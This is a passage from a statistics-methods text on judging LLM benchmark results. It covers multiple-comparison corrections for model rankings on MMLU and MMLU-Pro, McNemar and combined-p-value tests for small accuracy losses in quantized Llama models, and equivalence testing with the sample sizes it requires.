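As a demonstration, *evalci* reanalyzed MMLU scores for nine models, all taken from one table in Meta's Llama 3 report. It compared all 36 pairs and used Holm's method to correct for the number of comparisons. The table below shows the eight pairs of neighbors in the ranking. An adjusted p-value is the original multiplied up to include this correction, so readers can compare it directly with 5%.

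| Higher model | Lower model | Scores | Gap (points) | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 89.9%, 89.1% | 0.8 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 405B | 89.1%, 87.3% | 1.8 | 0.0036 |
| Llama 3 405B | GPT-4 (0125) | 87.3%, 85.1% | 2.2 | 0.0036 |
| GPT-4 (0125) | Llama 3 70B | 85.1%, 83.6% | 1.5 | 0.0036 |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 83.6%, 82.6% | 1.0 | 0.065 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Mixtral 8x22B | 82.6%, 76.9% | 5.7 | 0.0036 |
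| Mixtral 8x22B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.9%, 70.7% | 6.2 | 0.0036 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 70.7%, 69.4% | 1.3 | 0.065 |

Three of the eight gaps, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, are significant before Holm's correction, with p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03, but not after it. All three have an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Holm's method works from the smallest p-value to the largest, and after the 33 pairs with smaller p-values, it multiplies the last three by 3, 2 and 1. The first product is 0.065. The other two are raised to 0.065 because an adjusted value can't be lower than the one before it, so the three gaps aren't necessarily equally uncertain.

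Including only the eight neighboring pairs in the family, instead of all 36, would have led to the same conclusion, because the same three tests would have remained at the end with the same multipliers. Controlling the false discovery rate with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would have changed the conclusion. All 36 pairs would have passed, since even the largest p-value was below 5%.

A more serious limitation is that Meta published only totals. *evalci* rebuilt a list of 14,042 right and wrong answers for each model to match its total, but a total doesn't show which questions the model got right. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are consistent with any flip rate from 0.8% (Claude solved everything that GPT-4o solved) to 21% (the two models never missed the same question). *evalci* therefore had to use an unpaired test, which in effect treats the models' errors as unrelated and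 implies a flip rate of 19%.

Wang's rule of thumb would put it at about 9%. With paired standard errors from that rule, all three doubtful gaps have p-values of 0.2% or less and easily pass Holm's method. They also pass if the correlation between the models' question scores is only 0.3, the bottom of the range Anthropic reports. *evalci* presents its count of three as an upper bound, and the true count of gaps that sampling noise could explain may well be zero.

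Other sources of doubt would remain. Meta's table doesn't show whether every score came from the same evaluation setup, and different prompts could account for a point. The choice of subjects also matters if the claim is about knowledge in general. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) studied 15 other models on MMLU's 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. They computed a range of possible ranks for each model by counting how many rivals were significantly better and how many significantly worse. Each model had a single possible rank when they treated every answer as a separate observation, but when they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the ranges overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth.

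### Six models on MMLU-Pro

Mandujano Reyes had models' answers to individual questions, which *evalci* lacked. The makers of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, had published these answers for many models. Mandujano Reyes chose six open models with similar scores and about 7 billion parameters each, and compared them on 1,497 of the 12,032 questions, sampled proportionally from all 14 subjects. Accuracy ranged from 23.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 to 29.1% for Mistral-7B-v0.1. Of the 15 pairs of models, the table lists the six with the smallest p-values.

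| Higher model | Lower model | Gap (points) | Paired p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 5.3 | <0.001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 4.0 | 0.001 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Yi-6B | 3.8 | 0.003 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 3.7 | 0.009 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 |
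| Yi-6B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 3.3 | 0.010 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Yi-6B | 2.5 | 0.051 | 0.0050 | 0.0200 |

Five pairs differ significantly without a correction, and three do with either Bonferroni or Holm. Benjamini–Hochberg, which Mandujano Reyes did not apply, would keep all five. No two neighbors in this ranking differ significantly, even without a correction, because their gaps are 0.1 to 1.7 points and the standard error of a difference is about 1.3 points. The full benchmark, with eight times as many questions, would have cut that standard error to a little under half a point.

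Mistral-7B-v0.1's lead over Yi-6B is statistically significant under one method but not the other. The paired test gives a p-value just below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes also fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effects of model, subject and question together and uses one pooled standard error for every pair of models instead of a separate one for each. That raises the standard error for this pair from 1.27 to 1.30 points and the p-value to 0.0034, just above the threshold.

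Both analyses are legitimate. Mandujano Reyes uses the case to illustrate how fragile a borderline ranking claim can be, but this claim is somewhat less fragile than that suggests, because the difference meets Holm's threshold for this pair (0.0038) with either standard error. An interval of roughly 1 to 6 points describes the lead better than a significance verdict that changes with the second decimal place of a standard error.

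### One test for all the models together

Many statisticians recommend an omnibus test before any pairwise comparison. It asks a single question, whether all the models could be equally good, and so has a single 5% chance of a false alarm. The usual version for models that answer the same questions is a repeated-measures analysis of variance. It splits each score into four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + question effect + leftover noise

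The test statistic F compares the variation between the models' averages with the variation expected from the leftover noise alone. If the models are equal, F is about 1. For the six models on MMLU-Pro, it was 4.45, with a p-value of 0.0005. An analysis that ignored which questions the models had in common gave an F of 2.90 and a p-value of 0.013, because it counted differences in difficulty between questions as noise. In the simulation with four equal models, the omnibus test gave a false alarm in 5.2% of runs.

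A significant omnibus test means that at least one model differs from another, without identifying which. Some researchers treat it as permission to run uncorrected pairwise tests. Lazic (2021), in *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives*, points out that this practice, called Fisher's least significant difference, controls false positives adequately only with three groups. Suppose three of four models are equal and the fourth is much worse. The omnibus test will almost always be significant because of the worse model, and the three uncorrected tests among the equal models will then produce at least one false positive about 12% of the time. With three models, one of them much worse, only one equal pair remains, so the rate stays at 5%. Lazic found about 3,700 papers from three large scientific publishers that reported using the method.

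Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate with or without an omnibus test. The omnibus test is still useful when many models differ slightly but no single pair stands out.

### What counts as one family

All these corrections take the list of tests as given, but researchers choose the list. Lazic notes that a family could reasonably be all the tests in a figure, on a research question or in a whole paper, and that researchers can weaken the correction by splitting their tests into many small families. (Tests that somebody ran and never reported can't be counted at all.)

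Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, show how much can depend on this choice. They tested whether models give in when a user wrongly objects to an answer, and found that moving a formatting instruction from one message to another made one model give in more and another give in less. The difference between the two models had a p-value of 0.0059. Holm's method sets the threshold for that result at 0.0167 in a family of the paper's six primary tests, 0.0042 among the 13 tests from the same experiment and 0.0021 among all 41 tests. The result is significant only in the smallest family, which they adopted. They reasonably argue that the larger families count repeated experiments and routine checks as new claims. A skeptic could still object that choosing among the families affects the result, though readers can see all three.

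In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained models in 26 separate runs to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with users instead of giving the answer the model has most reason to believe. They took the widest option and treated all 166 tests in the paper as one family, reasoning that the false discovery rate describes the whole set of comparisons a paper reports. Of these tests, 77 remained significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, all with p-values of 0.0228 or less. At the limit the method allows, about four of the 77 would be expected to be false positives, but nobody can tell which. Bonferroni would have required a p-value below 0.0003.

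A larger family of tests doesn't always make Benjamini–Hochberg stricter. The cutoff rises with the number of results that pass, so dozens of strong effects in the family make it easier for weak ones to pass too. A correction also can't establish what a significant result means. One of the 77 was a 24-point fall in sycophancy in a model that had collapsed into giving the same answer whatever the user said.

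The most useful guide seems to be a rule in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which defines a family as a set of "tests among which one could have chosen a winner". A leaderboard is a family by this rule, because readers look through it for the models that stand out. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to eight systems for adapting language models to many languages. It corrects for all 28 pairs rather than for a shortlist comparing the best systems with the original model, because the results would have determined which systems made the shortlist.

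The family of comparisons to correct for can also depend on which models the reader is interested in. Neuhof and Benjamini offer one rank interval that corrects only for comparisons between a given model and the 14 others, which is enough for someone who was interested in that model before seeing the ranking. Another corrects for all 210 one-sided comparisons among the 15 models. It is wider but remains valid for models that readers pick out after seeing the ranking.

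### The cost in power

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to detect. If the true gap between two models is large enough for a single test to detect it 80% of the time, a Bonferroni correction for 15 pairs lowers that chance to 45%, and a correction for 36 pairs lowers it to 35%. Restoring it to 80% for 36 pairs would take about twice as many questions.

In small studies, correcting for multiple comparisons can make a significant result impossible. *Language Unalignability* (2026) made 16 comparisons of translation quality, each based on differences for nine models. Its exact test considers all 512 ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the nine differences, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/512, or 0.4%. Correcting for 16 comparisons multiplies that by 16, to 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. No result could have been significant, however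 large, and the paper reports estimates and intervals instead.

Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, argues that researchers often correct for multiple tests unnecessarily. The family-wise error rate matters for a claim that at least one difference in a set is real. If a researcher instead draws a separate conclusion from each test, each conclusion has its own 5% error rate, and running 19 other tests doesn't change that. With two tests at p-values of 0.010 and 0.040, a Bonferroni threshold of 0.025 would discard the second finding to control an error rate that is irrelevant to both conclusions.

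Rubin is right about anyone who wanted a particular comparison from the start. A company choosing between Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat can use the p-value of 0.009 without correction, because it planned that one test in advance. Someone who found the same pair by scanning all 15 pairs does need a correction, because they noticed it for its low p-value. Most people use leaderboards this way. Researchers who care about several comparisons can also fix their order in advance and test each at the full 5%, stopping at the first non-significant result. Lazic counts this among the ways to avoid any real correction, but that objection holds only if the order is chosen from the data.

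The claim that the top-scoring model on a leaderboard is really the best needs no correction, even though the data determine which model that is. Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, proved for a broad class of statistical models that an ordinary two-sided test between the winner and the runner-up is a valid test of this claim. Sood (2025), in *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure*, extended the result to correlated scores, which arise when models answer the same questions. The test must then compare the winner with the model that is the fewest standard errors behind it, which may not be the runner-up. The error rate is highest, at exactly 5%, when two models are tied for best and the rest are far behind. More tied models would not raise it, because the runner-up would tend to score closer to the winner.

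On the MMLU-Pro sample, Mistral-7B-v0.1 led the runner-up by 1.3 points with a p-value of 0.30, so its first place could easily be luck. On MMLU, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 0.8 points, with an unpaired p-value of about 0.03. This is enough to conclude that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the nine, assuming Meta's scores are comparable, even though the same gap was not significant in the test of the full ranking.

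## Detecting small losses in quantized Llama models across six benchmarks

Corrections for multiple tests guard against reading too much into one lucky result. Compressed models raise the opposite problem, because the loss on any one benchmark is often too small to be convincing. Several small losses together may still be good evidence that the model has got worse.

Quantization compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of the usual 16. This saves memory and time but adds rounding error. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) developed tests for whether changes like this have reduced a model's accuracy. They applied them mainly to two open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which have about 8 and 70 billion parameters.

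The six benchmarks have 25,282 questions. They are BBH (5,761 questions on varied reasoning), GPQA (1,192 on graduate-level science), IFEval (541 instructions, where a program can check whether the model followed them), MATH (5,000), MMLU-Pro (12,032) and MuSR (756 on multi-step reasoning about short stories). For the 70B model, the researchers left out MATH because a fault in reading the answers put even the original model's score near zero, so 20,282 questions remained.

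As controls, they ran the uncompressed 8B model four more times. One run repeated the same command, and the others used different serving software, one graphics processor instead of eight, or an older type of processor. Answers can differ between runs even at temperature zero, when they should in theory be identical, because computers round as they add. This means (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and software. The exact repeat changed the score on 331 questions, 328 of them in MATH, where the model writes out a solution and one different word can alter everything after it.

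### McNemar's test

Let b be the number of questions that the original model gets right and the compressed one gets wrong, and let c be the number where the reverse happens. The loss in accuracy is (b − c)/n. Statisticians know the coin-toss test used above for small benchmarks as McNemar's test, after Quinn McNemar, who published an approximate version in 1947. Here the tosses are the b + c flipped questions, and the p-value is the probability of at least b heads:

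p = [C(b+c, b) + C(b+c, b+1) + … + C(b+c, b+c)] / 2^(b+c)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to get k heads in m tosses. Kübler and colleagues use the exact probabilities and a one-sided test, so only an excess of losses counts as evidence. This halves the p-value compared with a two-sided test, which is reasonable if nobody would act on an apparent improvement.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) point out in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that the exact test is too cautious when there are few flips. They examine a mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For 17 losses against 4 gains, it lowers the one-sided p-value from 0.36% to 0.22%. With thousands of flips, the two versions give practically identical results.

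### Why the flip rate sets the noise

The test uses only the questions on which the two models disagree. If there is no true difference between them, the paired standard error given earlier is √(f/n), where f is the flip rate.

A quantized model is a near copy of the original, so the flip rate f is low. For two ordinary models that were both 42% accurate, like the 8B model, Wang's rule of thumb predicts a flip rate of 24%. With an 8-bit cache (the stored intermediate results for the text processed so far), the actual rate was 9%. The standard error of the difference was therefore 0.19 points, compared with 0.44 from the unpaired formula.

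The table shows how much this matters on 25,282 questions, with the normal approximation and a one-sided 5% test. Losses and standard errors are in percentage points.

| Flip rate | Standard error | Smallest significant loss | Chance of detecting a true loss of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.09 | 0.15 | 96% |
| 4% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 77% |
| 9% | 0.19 | 0.31 | 48% |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.46 | 28% |

Only flips carry information, so evaluators can save time by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. To find questions whose result never varied, Kübler and colleagues ran the 8B model ten times, with some randomness switched on, on a version of MMLU-Pro that requires written answers. Dropping those questions cut the benchmark from 12,032 questions to 6,807 but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache. The score on the trimmed set is no longer a very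 meaningful measure of ability, but the set can still be used to test for degradation.

### Three tests of the global null

The global null is the hypothesis that two models do not differ on any of the benchmarks tested. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to test it.

The pooled test adds up b and c across all the benchmarks and applies McNemar's test to the totals. It is strongest when compression lowers accuracy slightly on every benchmark. Benchmarks with many flips dominate the totals, and a large benchmark where compression causes no loss adds noise that can hide a loss on another.

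The largest-drop test checks for damage concentrated in a few benchmarks. It computes a z-score for each benchmark, (b − c)/√(b + c), and takes the largest. Each of many simulations then uses b + c fair coin tosses per benchmark to produce a new set of z-scores, and the largest is recorded. The p-value is the share of simulations in which this largest score matches or exceeds the real one, so it already accounts for picking the worst of six benchmarks.

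Fisher's method combines the benchmarks' separate p-values:

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

If there is no true difference, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so −2 ln p follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. The sum of these values over T independent benchmarks, X, then follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom, or 12 for six benchmarks. X can be large because several p-values are moderately low or because one is extremely low.

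The pooled test gives the same answer whether MMLU-Pro counts as one benchmark or as 14 subjects, but the other two tests do not. With the 8-bit cache, the 8B model's z-score on MMLU-Pro was 2.9. If the same loss were spread evenly over 14 equal subjects, each would have a z-score of about 0.8, too small to stand out in the largest-drop test. The split has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise someone could try several and pick the most convenient p-value.

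In simulations with up to 20 benchmarks, Kübler and colleagues found that each test had a false positive rate of about 5% or less. The pooled test had the most power when every benchmark lost 0.4 points, while the largest-drop test had the most when a single benchmark lost 1.6 points. In both cases, the power of Fisher's method was between that of the other two.

### Adding up z-scores

Stouffer's method is simpler than any of these. It adds the z-scores and divides by the square root of their number:

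Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_T)/√T

If there is no true difference, each z-score has a variance of 1. The sum of T independent z-scores then has a variance of T, and dividing the sum by √T gives an ordinary z-score. The method is named after the sociologist Samuel Stouffer. *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007) traces it to an obscure footnote in a 1949 study of soldiers, which added three z-values and divided by √3.

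Suppose a new model leads an old one by 1.5 points on each of twelve benchmarks, with a standard error of 1.5 points on each. Every z-score is then 1, which gives a one-sided p-value of 16%, so each result is weak evidence on its own. The combined z-score is 12/√12, or about 3.5, with a p-value of 0.03%. Averaging the gains leads to the same conclusion, because the average is still 1.5 points but its standard error is only 1.5/√12, or 0.43. Both calculations assume that the twelve errors are independent, and correlated errors would make the combined evidence weaker.

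The result depends heavily on the choice of test. The table gives one-sided p-values for this case and for the opposite case, in which one benchmark has a z-score of 3.46 and the other eleven show no difference.

| Pattern of results | Stouffer | Fisher | Largest z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 on all twelve | 0.03% | 0.7% | 87% |
| z = 3.46 on one, 0 on eleven | 16% | 13% | 0.3% |

*Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) explains why no method is best in general. Fisher's method is particularly sensitive to the smallest p-value, while Stouffer's is more of a compromise among all of them, and each method has the most power in some settings. Researchers should choose a method before seeing the results, based on the kind of difference they expect.

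Apart from using exact probabilities, the pooled test amounts to a weighted version of Stouffer's test. It adds the benchmarks' z-scores after multiplying each by the square root of that benchmark's number of flips.

### What the tests found

The table shows the four controls and seven of the 13 compressed models in the study. A plus sign means that accuracy rose.

| Model | Change (points) | Flip rate | Pooled p | Largest-drop p | Fisher p |
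|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, same command again | +0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 8B, other software | +0.08 | 2.8% | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 8B, one processor | +0.01 | 2.4% | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 8B, older processors | +0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 8B, 8-bit weights (w8a16) | −0.11 | 4.5% | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 8B, 8-bit floating point (FP8) | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
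| 8B, 8-bit cache | −0.79 | 9.0% | 0.000017 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | −0.61 | 4.2% | 0.000013 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |
| 70B, 8-bit cache | −0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |
| 70B, dynamic FP8 | −0.20 | 3.2% | 0.063 | 0.113 | 0.061 |

In the controls, between 1.3% and 2.8% of the questions flipped without any net loss, and no test came close to a false positive. The 8B model with an 8-bit cache best shows the method's value. Its loss of 0.79 points looks minor and is uneven across benchmarks, yet all three tests easily reject the global null. An unpaired one-sided test would have given a p-value of about 4%.

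The next table breaks down each result by benchmark. Each cell gives the number of questions that flipped from right to wrong, followed by the number that flipped from wrong to right.

| Benchmark | 8B, 8-bit cache | 8B, 8-bit weights | 70B, 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 250 / 234 | 79 / 83 | 118 / 120 |
| GPQA | 25 / 25 | 17 / 4 | 14 / 6 |
| IFEval | 23 / 23 | 30 / 26 | 5 / 8 |
| MATH | 448 / 347 | 303 / 270 | not used |
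| MMLU-Pro | 479 / 393 | 138 / 163 | 310 / 254 |
| MuSR | 16 / 20 | 10 / 3 | 6 / 7 |
| **Total** | **1,241 / 1,042** | **577 / 549** | **453 / 395** |

With the 8-bit cache, the 8B model answered 199 fewer questions correctly overall, including 101 fewer in MATH and 86 fewer in MMLU-Pro. It had no net change on GPQA and IFEval and improved by half a point on MuSR.

### Is a 0.3-point loss detectable?

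The paper's abstract states that losses as small as 0.3% "can be confidently attributed to actual degradations rather than noise". The evidence is a 0.29-point loss for the 70B model with an 8-bit cache, but this result doesn't support that much confidence.

Kübler and colleagues call a model degraded if any of the three tests has a p-value below 5%. Running three tests at 5% each can produce false positives up to 15% of the time, as they acknowledge, although the rate in their simulations was usually lower. A Bonferroni correction would require at least one p-value below 1.7%. The 70B model's p-values were 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%, so it would not be called degraded under that correction.

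The correction is somewhat too strict, because the three tests use the same data and tend to agree. If the researchers had committed in advance to the pooled test alone, its p-value of 2.5% would have been significant. But the two-sided equivalent is 5.0%, which is at the usual threshold, and the 95% interval for the loss runs from about zero to 0.6 points. All four controls used the 8B model, so there is no direct check on how much an unchanged 70B model's scores vary. MMLU-Pro accounts for 56 of the net 58 lost questions, so the result is mainly about that benchmark.

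The smallest loss that the study clearly establishes is 0.61 points, from storing both the weights and the activations (the values that pass between layers) of the 70B model in 8 bits. Its pooled p-value is 0.000013, which would remain significant after any reasonable correction. Detecting a loss of 0.3 points is still realistic. With these 20,282 questions and a flip rate of 4.2%, the pooled test would catch a true loss of that size about two times in three, and a lower flip rate or more questions would improve the odds.

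### When the tests disagree

The result for the 8B model with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations (w8a16) is harder to interpret. It answered 28 fewer of the 25,282 questions correctly than the unquantized model, and the pooled p-value of 21% is not significant. But the largest-drop test and Fisher's method both give p-values of about 1.3%, which remain significant after correcting for three tests.

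Both rejections depend largely on GPQA, where 17 questions flipped for the worse and 4 for the better. For the other five benchmarks, Fisher's method gives a p-value of 17%. GPQA has little effect on the pooled test because it supplies only 21 of the 1,126 flips, and MMLU-Pro's net gain of 25 questions outweighs GPQA's net loss of 13.

There are several reasons to suspect chance. Kübler and colleagues tested 13 compressed models with a rule whose false-positive rate is between 5% and 15%, so one or two false positives would be unsurprising even if compression did no harm. The 8B model with both weights and activations in 8 bits, a more drastic change, had almost as many gains (24) as losses (27) on GPQA. Some GPQA questions were also probably counted more than once, because the total of 1,192 is the sum of the benchmark's three published sets of 546, 448 and 198 questions, and each smaller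 set is part of the next larger one. If some of the 21 flips are repeats, the true p-value is higher. For example, nine distinct losses and two distinct gains would give 3.3% for GPQA alone instead of 0.4%.

However, results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, do suggest a loss. The researchers scored each answer by how closely its wording matched a correct one. Because such scores are not simply right or wrong, they replaced coin tosses with a permutation test, which swaps the two models' scores at random on each question and counts how often the difference is as large as the real one. A variant labeled "w816", presumably this model, scored 58.2% against the original's 59.2%, with a p-value of 0.14%. So 8-bit weights may well have made the model slightly worse, but the six benchmarks alone are weak evidence of this.

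### Fixed thresholds

Engineers often judge compressed models by a rule of thumb instead of a statistical test. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) described accuracy differences of up to 2 points as negligible and flip rates of 5% or more as potentially significant. They were describing their results, but Kübler and colleagues turned these thresholds into two rules and compared them with their own tests.

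The 2-point rule flags only two of the 13 compressed models: a pruned 8B model and a 4-bit 70B model that lost 39 points, probably because of a software bug. It misses the 4-bit 8B model, even though that model's loss of 1.73 points is nearly eight standard errors. A fixed threshold also doesn't account for the size of the benchmark. On IFEval, which has 541 questions, changing the serving software alone moved the score by 0.9 points.

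The flip-rate rule has a different weakness, which is that it ignores whether answers changed for better or worse. The FP8 version of the 8B model fails the rule because it flipped 8.7% of the questions, although slightly more of them changed for the better (1,106) than for the worse (1,095). The 8-bit cache had almost the same flip rate and a clear loss. The flip rate therefore measures the noise in an accuracy comparison, but not whether accuracy rose or fell.

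Rounding errors fix nearly as many answers as they spoil. Dutta and colleagues traced this to the model's confidence. Wrong answers tend to have a narrower lead over the second choice, so a small disturbance changes them more easily. When the researchers compressed Llama 2 70B to 4 bits with one common method, 13.2% of its wrong answers on MMLU changed, compared with 5.0% of its right ones. Some of the changed wrong answers became correct.

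Dutta and colleagues argue that flips matter even when they cancel out, because a company that swaps in a compressed model wants it to behave like the original. They found that models with many flips did noticeably worse in open-ended conversation despite similar accuracy. Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur without compression, so the flip rate has no natural null hypothesis.

One answer is to measure how often an unchanged model changes its decisions. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, did this for two models from Cloudflare that choose one option from a fixed list. Restarting the server, changing the software or changing how it grouped requests altered between 0% and 0.92% of 2,400 decisions. Compression to 4 bits altered more, between 3.5% and 5.8%. But a single repeat could have understated the noise more than fivefold,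 because three starts of one 4-bit model with identical settings differed, pair by pair, on 4, 22 and 22 decisions.

Their larger test, with 31,275 questions, shows that accuracy and flips measure different things. One 4-bit version of the bigger model got 436 answers wrong that the original had got right, and 430 right that the original had got wrong. McNemar's test finds no evidence of a loss in accuracy. But 1,000 answers changed in all, including 134 that went from one wrong answer to another, and that might matter to a customer who relied on any of them.

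### What rejecting the global null leaves open

Rejecting the global null means that accuracy probably fell on at least one benchmark, but not necessarily on all of them. The pruned 8B model is an extreme example. Its accuracy fell by 2.6 points overall, and Fisher's method gives a p-value with 34 zeros after the decimal point. The losses were on MATH and MMLU-Pro. The model gained 8 points on MuSR and 5 on IFEval, and each of those gains would be significant on its own. One-sided p-values ensure that only losses count as evidence. With two-sided ones, Fisher's method could reject the global null because of the gains.

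A claim about a particular benchmark needs its own test, corrected for the number of benchmarks. For the 8B model with an 8-bit cache, the one-sided p-values are 0.02% on MATH and 0.2% on MMLU-Pro, and both remain significant after Holm's correction for six tests. The results on the other four benchmarks are far from significant.

For claims between "at least one" and "all of them," *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) describes partial conjunction testing, which tests whether a difference exists on at least u of N datasets. For u = 2, the simplest version sets aside the smallest p-value and tests the global null on the rest. The result is significant for the 8-bit cache, so at least two benchmarks got worse. It is not significant for the w8a16 model, because setting aside GPQA leaves the p-value of 17%.

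Scores may also have fallen on the benchmarks without a significant loss. On IFEval, the 8-bit cache turned 23 correct answers wrong and corrected 23 others, for no net change. But IFEval has only 541 questions, so the 95% interval still extends about 2.5 points in either direction.

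## Auditing claims that compressed models match the originals

The 8-bit cache left the 8B Llama model's IFEval score unchanged, but a one-sided test on so few questions would miss a true loss of 2 points about half the time. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned medical researchers that misreading non-significant results is a far greater problem than overrating significant ones. Anyone who compresses a model may be tempted to make the same mistake, because they want to claim that nothing important has changed.

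### Testing for equivalence

No finite test can show that two models have exactly the same accuracy. It can show that the difference is smaller than an equivalence margin, the largest difference one declares in advance to be negligible. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for psychologists. Let m be the margin, d the observed difference and SE its standard error. One test has to rule out a loss of m or more, and the other a gain of m or more:

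(d + m)/SE > 1.645 and (m − d)/SE > 1.645

The value 1.645 is the z-score for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Together, the two conditions mean that the interval d ± 1.645 SE lies entirely between −m and +m. This is the 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% in each tail. Running two tests doesn't raise the false-positive rate to 10%, because the true difference can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once.

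A difference between two models' scores can be statistically significant, small enough for the models to count as equivalent, both or neither. With an equivalence margin of 2 points, the flip counts that Kübler and colleagues published for the 8B model include examples of all four cases.

| Comparison with the original | Change (points) | 90% interval | Significant loss | Equivalent within 2 points |
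|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point, all questions | +0.04 | −0.26 to +0.35 | No | Yes |
| 8-bit cache, all questions | −0.79 | −1.10 to −0.48 | Yes | Yes |
| 4-bit weights, all questions | −1.73 | −2.10 to −1.36 | Yes | No |
| 8-bit cache, IFEval only | 0.00 | −2.06 to +2.06 | No | No |

The 8-bit cache made the model worse, but by less than 2 points.

The first three rows pool six benchmarks, so they support a claim only about the average question. Claiming that a compressed model matches the original on every benchmark requires passing a separate equivalence test on each. These tests need no correction for multiple testing, because the claim requires passing all of them, but the overall power falls quickly as benchmarks are added. With six independent tests that each have 80% power, two equally good models would pass all six only 26% of the time.

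### How many questions a claim needs

Suppose the two models are equally good, so that the standard error is √(f/n), where f is the flip rate. To rule out a loss of m, the observed difference has to be above −m + 1.645 SE. It will be above −0.842 SE 80% of the time, so the test has 80% power when m is (1.645 + 0.842) × SE. Solving for n gives:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √f / m)²

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applies this formula to flip rates from 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. Of these, 1,398 involve volunteers' compressed versions of 2023-era models, and 309 involve one vendor's compressed versions of Llama 3.1. The median flip rate on MMLU was 0.14, so a 2-point margin requires (2.487 × 0.374/0.02)², or about 2,160 questions. A 1-point margin requires four times as many, about 8,660.

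The formula gives 80% power for showing that a compressed model is not worse by m or more, which statisticians call non-inferiority. Singh also uses it to test equivalence in both directions, but the power then falls to 60% because 20% of results fail at each end. Lakens replaces 0.842 with 1.282, which reduces the failures to 10% at each end and raises the MMLU requirement to about 3,000. Someone concerned only about losses can use the smaller requirement that 0.842 gives.

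The table compares both requirements with the size of each benchmark, for a 2-point margin. The last column counts distinct questions.

| Benchmark | Median flip rate | Needed for "not worse" | Needed for equivalence | Questions available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 3.4% | 520 | 720 | 756 |
| BBH | 4.4% | 680 | 940 | 5,761 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 750 | 1,040 | 546 |
| IFEval | 5.2% | 800 | 1,110 | 541 |
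| MMLU-Pro | 5.3% | 830 | 1,150 | 12,032 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,180 | 1,640 | 1,319 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,160 | 3,000 | 14,042 |
| MATH | 14.1% | 2,190 | 3,030 | 5,000 |

GPQA is too small for either claim. At 80% power, the tightest "not worse" margin it supports is about 2.3 points with its largest set (546 questions) and 3.9 points with its smallest (198 questions).

These figures are minimums because they assume no true difference between the models. If the compressed model is half a point worse, only 1.5 points of a 2-point margin remain, and the requirement for "not worse" grows by 78%. The flip rates are rough guides, since those for IFEval and MMLU-Pro come from eight and five comparisons.

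Singh points out that GPQA needs fewer questions than MMLU despite being harder, because the number needed depends on the flip rate. That follows from the formula, but the two benchmarks' flip rates are not comparable. All the MMLU comparisons use older, volunteer-made models, while all the GPQA comparisons use newer vendor models, which flipped about a third as many answers overall. Auditing a recent compressed model on MMLU would probably take fewer than 2,160 questions.

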